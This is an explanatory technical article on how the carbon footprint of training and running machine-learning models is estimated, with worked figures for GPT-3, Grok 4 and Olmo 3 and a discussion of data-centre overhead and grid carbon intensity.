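# Estimating the carbon footprint of production machine-learning systems from research-scale and final-run figures

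## How a training carbon figure is calculated

The carbon footprint of a machine-learning model is the greenhouse gas emitted as a result of building and running it, largely through the electricity its computers use. Developers and researchers usually publish it as a single number, in tonnes, for "training" the model. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a body of example data. The amount of work counted as training varies widely between publications, so a reader who has only the tonnage cannot tell how much it covers.

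The carbon footprint of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is documented in unusual detail. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the larger model's main training run at 472 tonnes, all the runs that produced the released models at 647 tonnes, and the whole project at about 4,251 tonnes. Any of the three could be reported as the footprint of training Olmo 3. The French company Mistral, in a summary that Simon Willison quoted on a programming weblog, gave 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of "training Mistral Large 2", but that figure also includes 18 months of the model's use.

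Training is one of many stages in the life of a production model. Manufacturers make the chips and servers, and builders put up the data centre. Developers gather and clean the training data, often using other models to write some of it, and run experiments to choose a design and its settings. They then train the model in a long run that gives it general abilities (pretraining), followed by shorter runs that teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems (post-training). The model answers requests for months or years, and the hardware is eventually scrapped. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, divides this history into eight stages and finds that most of the literature deals with training and use. The literature also has no fixed definition of "life cycle". In some papers it covers only training and use, while in others it also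 includes data, buildings and hardware.

A research run is a training run that tests an idea, usually on a smaller model, less data or a simplified task. The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces the released model's weights, including post-training. A production system is a model in regular use by customers or inside a product, together with its retraining and the computing that serves its users. When developers publish a carbon figure at all, it usually covers the final training run or just the pretraining part of it. A figure's boundary is the list of activities, equipment and life stages it includes.

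### The formula

Most of these figures come from the same two multiplications, which Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, set out in essentially this form:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average power per chip (kW) × PUE

emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they are occupied gives GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator chip in AI training. A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip occupied for one hour, whatever work it does, so GPU-hours do not convert to electricity at a fixed rate. During Olmo 3's pretraining, each chip drew 620 to 649 watts. In reinforcement learning, a post-training method in which the model learns from its own scored attempts, one group of chips sat idle about three-quarters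 of the time while waiting for another group to produce those attempts, and drew 130 to 220 watts each. The make of chip matters as well. Morrison and colleagues estimated nearly equal emissions for Olmo 3's data generation (675 tonnes) and final runs (647 tonnes), although data generation took 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD hardware and the final runs took 1.5 million on NVIDIA hardware.

Average power is best measured with a meter. Without a reading, estimators start from the chip's rated power and adjust it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions for models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, multiplies the rating by a factor to account for the gap between theoretical peak and actual work. Without such an adjustment, the estimate can be far too high. Google rates its TPU v3 accelerator at 450 watts, but Patterson and colleagues measured averages of 245 to 310 watts per chip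 on four large models, including the chip's share of power for the rest of the server. Using the rating alone would have overstated the energy by 45 to 84 per cent.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.50, cooling and power distribution use half as much energy as the computing equipment. In 2020, the US average was 1.59, and the figure for Google's data centre in Iowa was 1.11.

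Carbon intensity is the greenhouse-gas emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It depends on the power stations that supply the site and on which of several kinds of emission factor the estimator picks. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, puts carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and the other greenhouse gases on one scale.

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are often missing. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) describes most research on training footprints as a sort of reverse engineering, because the chips' exact power consumption is not available. GPU-hours can be just as hard to find. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, and could establish GPU-hours for only 234 models, 26 per cent of the total. For 103 of those, it had to derive the number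 from the amount of computation and the type of chip. *Made in Hungary* (2026), which applies the formula to Hungarian language models, had the opposite problem with OTP's 13-billion-parameter model. The publication on that model gives 96 specialised chips and four months, roughly 280,000 chip-hours if they ran day and night, but neither the publication nor the source it cites gives any power or energy figure.

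Online calculators fill such gaps with typical values. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues compared two of them with their own results for the same models, choosing the nearest location each calculator offered. One calculator's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the team's figures, and the other's from 0.91 to 2.42 times. An error of a factor of two is therefore not unusual for a figure based on typical values, even when the boundary is not in dispute.

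### GPT-3, line by line

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, is tiny by current standards, but it makes a good historical example because every input is in print. Patterson and colleagues used 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips, 14.8 days, 330 watts per chip, a PUE of 1.10 and 0.429 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour:

- 10,000 chips × 14.8 days × 24 hours ≈ 3.55 million GPU-hours
- 3.55 million GPU-hours × 0.33 kW ≈ 1,170 MWh at the servers
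- 1,170 MWh × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 MWh for the data centre
- 1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg per kWh ≈ 552 tonnes of CO2e

The top line is a reconstruction, not a log of the run. The 10,000 chips come from an NVIDIA press release. Patterson and colleagues calculated the duration by dividing the total computation OpenAI had published, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (a FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation), by the combined speed of the chips, each of which OpenAI told them achieved 24.6 trillion operations per second. An error in the chip count would not affect the GPU-hours, because the calculated duration would change in inverse proportion. For example, 1,000 chips for 20 weeks use the same GPU-hours as 10,000 chips for two weeks.

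OpenAI also supplied the power reading and the PUE. The carbon intensity is the least certain input because it is the US average for 2020, not a value for the Microsoft data centre where the model trained. The difference could be large. The Google sites in the same study ranged from 0.201 to 0.545 kg per kilowatt-hour before any allowance for clean-energy purchases. At those intensities, GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would have produced about 259 or 701 tonnes.

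The 552 tonnes cover emissions from the electricity used in one training run. They exclude failed attempts, experiments, chip manufacturing and every request served since 2020.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Epoch multiplied those hours by the chip's 700-watt maximum, by 0.75 for typical power draw during training, by 2.03 for the other hardware around the chips and by a PUE of 1.2, which gave about 310 GWh. At 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour for natural gas, the emissions came to 154,000 tonnes. These estimates are about 240 times GPT-3's training energy and 280 times its emissions.

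The table lists both alongside a research-scale run from Patterson and colleagues, the training of a translation model called Transformer (Big) on eight chips in an average US data centre.

| | Transformer (Big) | GPT-3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 672 | 3.55 million | 246 million |
| Average power per chip, with its share of other computing equipment | 296 W | 330 W | about 1,070 W |
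| PUE | 1.59 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| Energy | 0.316 MWh | 1,287 MWh | 310,000 MWh |
| Carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh) | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.49 |
| Emissions | 0.136 t | 552 t | 154,000 t |

The Grok 4 column is much less certain than the other two. Epoch AI warns that its GPU-hours come largely from xAI's often vague public statements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes for the same model, less than half the column's figure, while its 588 tonnes for GPT-3 is close to the older estimate. Grok 4's footprint is also unlikely to be an upper limit. According to Epoch AI, the power draw of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, but Stanford HAI could find no power data for many of the newest models.

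### From a small run to a production system

Estimating the footprint of a production system from an earlier metered run that led to it, such as Transformer (Big), requires knowing how much larger the final run is, what the power reading omits, how much compute was used before the final run, and what happens after release.

Most of the difference between the Transformer (Big) and GPT-3 figures comes from the size of the training runs. GPT-3 needed about 19,500 times as many FLOP but only about 4,100 times as much energy, because its chips did 3.7 times as much arithmetic per second for about a tenth more power and its data centre had less overhead. Scaling the smaller run's energy by computation alone would therefore give a figure nearly five times too high.

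Measuring power only at the accelerator chip makes the carbon figure too low, because it misses the host processors, memory, network and cooling. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues multiplied the chip readings by 1.74 to account for the other computing equipment and then by a PUE of 1.2, which slightly more than doubled them. Emissions from making the hardware need a separate estimate because they are not included in a data centre's electricity use.

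Ostrovsky writes that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and abandoned models as on final runs. The R&D multiplier is the ratio of total project compute to final-run compute. It can be measured in GPU-hours, energy, emissions or money, and its value depends on the unit.

After release the footprint keeps growing. Patterson and colleagues express this with a simple sum:

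footprint = (training energy + number of queries × energy per query) × carbon intensity

Stanford HAI notes that, for a widely used model, the energy spent on queries can exceed the training energy within months. An emissions total for a production system therefore means little without a stated period of use, and spreading the training emissions over that use (amortisation) depends on how long the model stays in service. Adding training and use together is still incomplete, since a product's developers may retrain the model several times.

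An estimator may multiply these factors together only if each one applies to the result of the previous one. The Olmo 3 accounts can be used to check this. Chip readings alone would have put the final runs at about 310 tonnes, and multiplying by the combined overhead factor of 2.088 gives 647 tonnes for the data centre. Development added 2,757 tonnes, which brings the subtotal to 3,404 tonnes and makes the emissions multiplier 5.26. That multiplier does not cover data generation (675 tonnes) or hardware manufacture (172 tonnes), so these are added separately to reach the published total of 4,251 tonnes, which excludes use after release. Applying the GPU-hour multiplier of 5.6 to tonnes instead would have made the subtotal more than 200 tonnes too high, because an average hour of development used less electricity than an average hour of the final runs.

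Double counting is the more common danger when the factors come from different papers. Someone who has read that a server needs 1.74 times the power of its accelerators might multiply GPT-3's 552 tonnes by that factor and get 961. But the 330 watts in the GPT-3 calculation already include the memory, fans, network interface and host processor, so the extra 409 tonnes would represent electricity that was never used. A V100 is rated at 300 watts, so an average of 330 suggests that the measurement covered more than the chip.

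## Scaling an estimate up from a small experiment

Developers often estimate the energy a much larger training run will use from a small research run they have already measured, because small runs are easy to meter. The simplest method multiplies the small run's energy by the ratio of the two models' sizes. The result can be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, because the work of training also depends on things other than model size. A sounder method starts from the amount of arithmetic the larger run requires, then converts it into chip time and energy.

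### From parameters and tokens to energy

A model's size usually means the number of its parameters, or weights. Developers count language data in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the computation is approximately

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on Olmo 3's predecessor, uses this approximation and credits it to Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published it in 2020. Six is a rounded value, and *Hugging Carbon* gives a usual range of 5 to 8, depending partly on how much computation goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each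 token to the ones before it.

Converting FLOP to chip time requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which a training job achieves:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is far below 100 per cent even in well-run jobs. GPT-3's V100 chips achieved 24.6 trillion FLOP per second out of a peak of 125 trillion, or 20 per cent. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives 43 per cent for its 7-billion-parameter model and 41 per cent for its 32-billion one, both on NVIDIA H100 chips.

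Once the GPU-hours are known, average power per chip and the data centre's overheads give the energy. For the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model, with NVIDIA's rated peak for the H100, 649 watts per chip and the combined overhead factor of 2.088, the calculation runs:

- 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.41) ≈ 2.6 billion chip-seconds, or 723,000 GPU-hours
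- 723,000 GPU-hours × 0.649 kW × 2.088 ≈ 980 MWh

Morrison and colleagues report 1,050,287 GPU-hours and 1,423 MWh for this run. The estimate is 31 per cent too low, even though it uses the run's own utilisation and power.

A small part of the shortfall comes from assuming 6 operations per parameter per token. Ettinger and colleagues also report a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, at which 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 779,000 GPU-hours. The published speed and utilisation imply about 6.5 operations per parameter per token. For the 7-billion-parameter model they imply 7.9, most likely because attention accounts for a larger share of a small model's computation.

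Most of the shortfall is time in which the chips ran more slowly than the quoted speed or did no training at all. Ettinger and colleagues measured the speed at the end of each phase, after improving some runs already under way. Someone who plans a run from a benchmark of its best speed will leave out this time.

### More data and sparse models

Scaling an estimate by parameter count alone ignores the amount of training data, which developers usually increase along with model size. In the largest of the small-scale experiments behind Olmo 3's data choices, models of 1 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model has 32 times as many parameters and was trained on 55 times as many tokens, so its pretraining took about 1,760 times the computation. Multiplying the small run's energy by 32 would give less than 2 per cent of the estimate scaled by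 computation.

Even among full-size models, one with fewer parameters can take more energy to train. Google's chatbot Meena has 2.6 billion parameters and its T5 model has 11 billion, but Patterson and colleagues measured 232 MWh for training Meena and 86 MWh for T5. Scaling T5's figure down by parameter count would have given about 20 MWh for Meena, too low by a factor of 11. Meta disclosed 291 tonnes of CO2e for training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,900 tonnes for the Llama 3 version of the same size, which it trained on far more text.

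Sparse models cause errors in the other direction. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token. Google's Switch Transformer has 1,500 billion parameters, 8.6 times as many as GPT-3, but uses only 0.1 per cent of them per token. Training it took 179 MWh and about a quarter of GPT-3's computation. Scaling GPT-3's computation by total parameters would overstate Switch Transformer's by a factor of 33, and the energy estimate would be even further off because Google's chips did more arithmetic per unit of electricity.

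The usual remedy is to count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a Google model that has seven times as many parameters. GLaM activates at most 95 billion parameters per token, while GPT-3 activates 175 billion. Training GLaM used 2.8 times less energy, partly because it ran on newer chips. The correction is only approximate. *Hugging Carbon* adjusts its formula for mixture-of-experts models but still estimates 30 tonnes for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI, compared with a disclosed figure of 18 tonnes.

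### The assumptions behind a size ratio

The inference "small run × size ratio = large run" is valid only under several conditions:

- The larger model needs the same computation per parameter to reach its goal.
- The chips achieve the same utilisation.
- Each chip draws the same power.
- The hardware is the same.
- Crashes, restarts and delays take up no time, or the same share of it in both runs.

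The computation needed to reach a goal depends on the model's design and on when its developers stop. Evolved Transformer, a translation model from Google, matched the accuracy of Transformer (Big) with 36 per cent fewer FLOP. Patterson and colleagues suggest that T5's total is low for its size because its developers stopped once accuracy was good enough. Procedures can also change with model size. The Olmo 3 developers ran mid-training, a short stage on selected data, once for their 7-billion-parameter model and twice for the 32-billion-parameter one, using a different data order each time and averaging the two sets of weights.

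Utilisation varies by a factor of two among the large models with published figures. An estimator who applied Olmo 3's 43 per cent to GPT-3 would get less than half its GPU-hours. It is also hard to predict whether a larger model will have higher or lower utilisation. Chips handle the larger blocks of arithmetic in a bigger model efficiently, but spreading the model over more servers requires more communication between them. Faiz, Jiang and Chen's *End-To-End Carbon Footprint Assessment and Modeling of Deep Learning* describes LLMCarbon, a tool that predicts a model's footprint before training. In its regression, utilisation rises with model size if developers divide the work well, but Olmo 3's utilisation fell slightly, from 43 per cent for the smaller model to 41 per cent for the larger.

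Power per chip isn't constant either. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured training and inference jobs on NVIDIA A100 chips and found that jobs of nearly equal length differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per chip. Two jobs can keep a chip busy for the same time but move very different amounts of data, and moving data takes a lot of energy. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that one access to main memory takes about 6,000 times the energy of a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Power per chip can also vary between stages of training a single model. In the Olmo 3 accounts, chips training the 7-billion-parameter version drew about 621 watts in pretraining and about 348 watts in a later stage on long documents.

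*Hugging Carbon* reduces a chip's rated power and its peak speed by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the estimate. This treats power as proportional to speed, with a chip at 20 per cent of its peak speed drawing 20 per cent of its rated power. GPT-3's chips ran at 20 per cent of peak speed, but their average power, including their share of the server's, exceeded the chip's rating. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on its other terms, especially a multiplier for restarts, debugging and other delays.

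A change of hardware can outweigh all of this. In the same Google data centre, training Transformer (Big) would take 221 kWh on NVIDIA's P100 chips and 40 kWh on Google's TPU v2, for the same number of FLOP. Specification sheets are a poor guide to such differences. By specification, the V100 does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the TPU v3, but in the large language models that Patterson and colleagues examined in 2021, the TPU v3 did twice as much per watt as the V100.

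In the Olmo 3 project, lost time grew with scale. Pretraining took 10 per cent more GPU-hours than the quoted speed implies for the smaller model, and 35 per cent more for the larger one. Ettinger and colleagues write that the larger run occupied 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and 1,024 GPUs for another 35, including recovery from crashes. That comes to about 977,000 GPU-hours, 7 per cent fewer than Morrison and colleagues count for the same run. The team also lost time in a later stage, when instability took up at least one of the roughly five days of reinforcement learning for the first 32-billion-parameter release.

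### From Olmo 3 7B to Olmo 3 32B

Olmo 3 is a good test of the size ratio because one team trained both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models on the same cluster and published accounts of each. Going by the rounded sizes in their names, the larger model has 4.57 times as many parameters. The "base" in these accounts covers pretraining, mid-training, an extension to long documents and a first round of post-training that all later variants share. It took 246,513 GPU-hours and 315,366 kWh for the smaller model, and 1,120,912 GPU-hours and 1,514,671 kWh for the larger, or 4.55 times the GPU-hours and 4.80 times the energy.

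Multiplying the small run by 4.57 would therefore have predicted the large run's GPU-hours to within 1 per cent and its energy to within 5 per cent. This close match is a coincidence, not strong evidence for the method, because the two runs used different amounts of data. Morrison and colleagues label both pretraining runs "6T", for 6 trillion tokens, but according to the technical report, the smaller model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens and the developers stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion. The labels also give 50 billion tokens for both long-document stages, while the technical report gives 100 billion for the larger model.

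For each stage, the table compares the ratio predicted from parameter and token counts with the ratios in the published accounts. Each number is the 32-billion-parameter model's value divided by the 7-billion-parameter model's.

| Stage | Parameters × tokens | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.24 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Mid-training | 9.14 | 5.99 | 8.04 |
| Long-document extension | 9.14 | 4.91 | 7.64 |
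| Shared post-training | 8.90 | 7.50 | 8.59 |
| Whole base | 4.38 | 4.55 | 4.80 |
| Further post-training, reasoning model (Think) | – | 9.61 | 11.55 |
| Further post-training, instruction model (Instruct) | – | 1.71 | 1.22 |

Several differences nearly cancel in pretraining. Scaling by parameters and tokens gives 4.24 times the GPU-hours for the larger model. That model needed about 18 per cent less arithmetic per parameter and token, which lowers the ratio, but its lower utilisation raises the ratio by 5 per cent, and the extra time lost to slow running and crashes raises it by another 23 per cent. Together these give the 4.48 in the table. Each chip also drew about 4.5 per cent more power, which brings the energy ratio to 4.68. On another cluster, with fewer crashes or a different length of text, the same differences could easily have all raised the ratio or all lowered it.

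Model size was almost useless for predicting the energy used in later post-training, which depended more on how long the developers chose to continue than on the number of parameters. For the Think model, later post-training took 11.55 times as much energy at the larger size, largely because the developers continued reinforcement learning for 18.7 billion tokens rather than 8.7 billion. For the Instruct model, it took only 1.22 times as much, and the smaller model used more energy than the larger one to generate its practice answers during reinforcement learning. All these figures are for final runs, which made up 18 per cent of the project's GPU-hours outside data generation.

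Across a wider set of models, emissions seem to grow more slowly than computation. *Hugging Carbon* fits a regression in which emissions rise with training FLOP to the power 0.83, for a given chip family and electricity grid. On that trend, ten times the computation goes with 6.8 times the emissions, and a thousand times the computation with about 310 times the emissions. Scaling a very small run's emissions up a thousandfold, in proportion to computation, would therefore overestimate them by a factor of about three. But many of the emissions figures in the regression are estimates, and the trend may partly reflect better engineering at organisations that train large models. In Olmo 3's pretraining, where the team and cluster stayed the same, energy use grew slightly faster than computation.

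### The Evolved Transformer dispute

The best-known error in this field was an overestimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program generates thousands of candidate designs, trains each for a while and keeps the best. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts estimated that the search David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang had run at Google to produce Evolved Transformer emitted 284 tonnes. Two years later Patterson and colleagues, including all three Google researchers, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes.

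Strubell's team had the right number of training steps, 979 million over about 15,000 candidates, but the wrong cost per step. They took that cost from Transformer (Big), a full-size model that needed 84 hours on eight P100 chips for 300,000 steps. The Google team had run the search on a small proxy task, a cheaper stand-in for the real one, and scaled up only the winning designs. Their proxy used a smaller model, Transformer (Base), which made each step 2.3 times cheaper. It also processed 4,096 tokens per step where the full-size model processed 32,768, which saved another factor of 8. As reconstructed by Patterson and colleagues, the original calculation and the corrected one are:

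- 8 chips × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds of CO2e per chip-hour ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes
- 1 chip × 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours per step × 0.2855 pounds of CO2e per chip-hour ≈ 33,500 pounds, or 15.2 tonnes

The proxy task accounts for the whole 18.7-fold difference between the two. The hardware and data centre account for the remaining factor of nearly 5, from 15.2 down to 3.2 tonnes, which brings the combined factor to 88. Google's TPU v2 chips used 3.3 times less energy than Strubell's figures for the P100 implied, and its data centre had a PUE of 1.10, compared with the US average of 1.58 that Strubell's team used. The grid was slightly dirtier than the average they had assumed.

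Only the factor of 18.7 was a mistake. Strubell's team wanted to estimate what the search would emit on common hardware in an average US data centre, and 15.2 tonnes is a better estimate of that than 3.2. Even 15.2 may be too low, because the team estimated power at 189 watts per P100, including its share of the server, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts when training Transformer (Big) on that chip. If the search also drew 296 watts per chip, it would emit about 24 tonnes.

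The mistake was also easy to make because the search paper gave no energy or emissions figure and put the step count, the proxy configuration and the number of chips in three different sections. Patterson and colleagues, who corrected the estimate, agreed that the necessary information was scattered and that small proxies "may not be obvious" to an outside reader. In 2022 they called the error understandable. A careful reader could have found the proxy task in the search paper, but only people inside Google had access to the power readings and the details of the data centre.

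Press reports and some research papers then made a second, larger error by taking the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model. Developers run an architecture search once for a type of problem and then reuse the design it finds. According to Patterson and colleagues in 2022, readers believed that training Evolved Transformer took more than 2 million GPU-hours and emitted as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Training its medium-sized version takes 120 TPU v2 hours and emits 2.4 kilograms of CO2e, about 120,000 times less than the reported figure. Overestimating the search's emissions accounts for a factor of 88 in that gap, and mistaking the search for a training run accounts for the remaining factor of more than 1,300.

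Reusing a design can also save more emissions than the search for it produced. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer design in Meena saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times the 3.2 tonnes emitted by the search. The saving is less certain than the search figure because it is calculated against a run that never took place.

### How accurate calculators and predictors are

In 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own values. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.92 times the team's values by geometric mean, so its errors roughly balanced. Green Algorithms' estimates were 1.48 times those values, so it tended to overestimate. Results could also change with the settings. For Meena, the developers of Green Algorithms had published 164 tonnes, but the calculator gave 85 tonnes when set to a Google site in Virginia. The team's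 value was 96 tonnes.

Tools that monitor a job while it runs should be more accurate, because they read the chip's power sensor. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) checked static estimates and CodeCarbon, one of the most widely used monitoring tools, against external measurements in hundreds of experiments. The estimates followed the general pattern of energy use but were off by as much as 40 per cent. This matters for other validation studies because many treat CodeCarbon's output as the true value. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares CodeCarbon with EcoLogits, a calculator that works from a model's size and the length of its answers. Over 31 runs, the median ratio of CodeCarbon's reading to EcoLogits' estimate was 0.9. The agreement is encouraging, but the runs were inference rather than training, and CodeCarbon's own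 error could be larger than the gap between the two.

*Hugging Carbon* compares its estimates with figures that developers disclosed. The two are close for BLOOM, a large open model (25 tonnes estimated, 24.7 disclosed), and for Llama 3.1 405B (8,176 and 8,930). For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the estimate is 1,010 tonnes, just over half the disclosed 1,900. Meta's reports on its Llama models assume that every chip ran at full power throughout training, as Morrison and colleagues point out. Agreement with Meta's figures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with BLOOM's, which came from energy logs.

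Predictors such as LLMCarbon have a harder task because they must produce a figure before the run begins. LLMCarbon calculates the FLOP from a model's planned size and data, estimates utilisation from the number of chips and how the work is divided among them, and multiplies the resulting time by each component's peak power. Faiz and colleagues, who built it, report that its results differ from Google's published footprints by at most 8.2 per cent. This error is much smaller than that of the early calculators, but Faiz and colleagues were checking their own tool against a handful of well-documented models. They acknowledge that their utilisation data come from high-end chips and that the tool leaves out inefficient periods such as loading the model's weights.

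TokenJoule has the most detailed published test of this kind. It counts the operations and data transfers in each part of the chip, multiplies each count by the energy that operation or transfer is known to use, and adds the power an idle chip draws. Karfakis and colleagues did not tune it to any measured training job. Its average error was 4.4 per cent over 43 training runs on one A100 and 3.0 per cent over 27 runs on two to eight A100s. On inference measurements from another research group, its average error was 9.5 per cent, higher than on the team's own inference measurements. All of these tests were far smaller than a production run. The largest used eight chips in one server, while Olmo 3's larger model trained on up to 1,024. Karfakis and colleagues also metered repeated training steps after a warm-up, which leaves out crashes and restarts.

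## Overhead, grid electricity and hardware manufacture

To convert the electricity used by accelerator chips into a carbon footprint, the estimator scales it up to the consumption of the whole data centre, multiplies by a carbon intensity for that electricity, and adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Each step allows several defensible choices, and the choice of carbon intensity can change the result more than the other two combined.

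### From the chips to the data centre

Data-centre accelerators have built-in power sensors that software can read while a job runs. Morrison and colleagues read the sensors on Olmo 3's chips more than once a second. These readings cover the accelerator and the memory mounted with it, but not the rest of the server, including the host processors that prepare data and hand work to the accelerators.

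When a chip's power draw has not been measured, estimates usually use its rated maximum, often called its thermal design power. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* multiplies this rating by the duration of the training run, much as Meta did for its Llama models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 per cent of the rating for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai.

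Assuming that chips run at their full rated power is fairly accurate for pretraining. The H100 chips that trained the larger Olmo 3 model averaged 649 watts against a rating of 700, so this assumption would have overstated their energy use by 8 per cent. For the smaller model, the overestimate would have been 13 per cent.

An estimate that leaves out the servers and network can understate a run's power even if it overstates the chips' power. Taking 700 watts per chip and applying only a PUE of 1.2 gives 840 watts at the data centre's meter. Starting from the measured 649 watts per chip and including the servers and network as well gives 1,355 watts. The first estimate is 38 per cent lower.

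The server overhead factor accounts for computing equipment other than the accelerators. It is the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the accelerators alone. With Olmo 3's factor of 1.74 and PUE of 1.2 (2.088 combined), about 48 per cent of the data centre's electricity reached the accelerators, 35 per cent went to other computing equipment, and 17 per cent went to cooling and power distribution. PUE captures only the cooling and power distribution. A data centre with wasteful servers can still have an excellent PUE, because everything inside a server, including its fans, counts as computing equipment.

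The PUE is better founded than the 1.74 factor. The PUE came from Cirrascale, which hosts the training cluster. The 1.74 came from Epoch AI's general estimate for AI data centres, and Morrison and colleagues applied it both to their own NVIDIA cluster and to the AMD machines that generated data. About 1,700 of the project's 4,251 tonnes therefore depend on Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI used 2.03 for the equipment around the chips in its Grok 4 calculation, and that value would add roughly 680 tonnes to the Olmo 3 total.

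A measured split exists for BLOOM, the open model with 176 billion parameters that a research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat divided the machine's electricity consumption into three parts:

- 54.5 per cent was dynamic, the additional electricity that the computation itself used.
- 32 per cent was idle consumption, which the nodes (individual servers) drew simply because they were switched on.
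- 13.5 per cent went to infrastructure that the nodes shared.

Total consumption was therefore 1.83 times the dynamic part. This factor is not directly comparable to Olmo 3's 2.088 because the two multiply different quantities. A chip's sensor reading already includes the chip's idle power, so multiplying it by 1.83 would count some of that power twice.

Footprint estimates also need to account for the electricity that hardware uses while idle. A team may reserve a cluster for months and leave parts of it waiting between jobs. If estimators count only the hours in which jobs ran, no model's footprint will include the idle consumption. Luccioni and colleagues included it for BLOOM, which added 14.6 tonnes to the model's 24.7 tonnes of dynamic emissions. Idle consumption continues after training because the servers that answer users' requests rarely run at peak load. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM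 Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) notes that recent studies have begun to treat idle carbon as a main term in their models.

Fixed assumptions about power draw are least reliable for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's "trainer" chips, which were mostly idle and drew only 130 to 220 watts, averaged about 212 watts over 27,400 GPU-hours for the larger reasoning model. With the combined overhead factor, that comes to 12 MWh. Assuming the full 700-watt rating would have given 40 MWh, more than three times as much.

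The lower figure may be too low, because multiplying by 1.74 assumes that the rest of the server uses less power whenever the accelerators do. Host processors, switches and fans may not. If they had drawn the same power per chip as in pretraining, about 480 watts, the trainer's share would have been about 23 MWh. Only a meter on the whole server would show the actual figure. The uncertainty hardly affects the Olmo 3 total, since these chips used a small part of its electricity, but it would matter more for a project that used most of its computing for reinforcement learning.

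### From electricity to carbon

The emission factors that estimators use for carbon intensity vary widely by location. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) cite about 7 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for Sweden, 43 for France and 554 for Poland. Within the United States, regional grids range from 110 to 514.

Some emission factors count only the gases released by the power station. Life-cycle factors also count emissions from producing fuel and building the plant, so they are above zero even for wind and solar power. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses a life-cycle value of 0.025 kg per kilowatt-hour for a low-carbon mix.

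Most corporate reports follow the rules of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which writes standards for emissions accounting. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own generators, and Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes two ways to calculate Scope 2. The location-based method uses the average emission intensity of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the company's purchasing decisions, such as long-term contracts with wind farms or certificates showing that a generator supplied renewable electricity. Companies with such contracts must report both.

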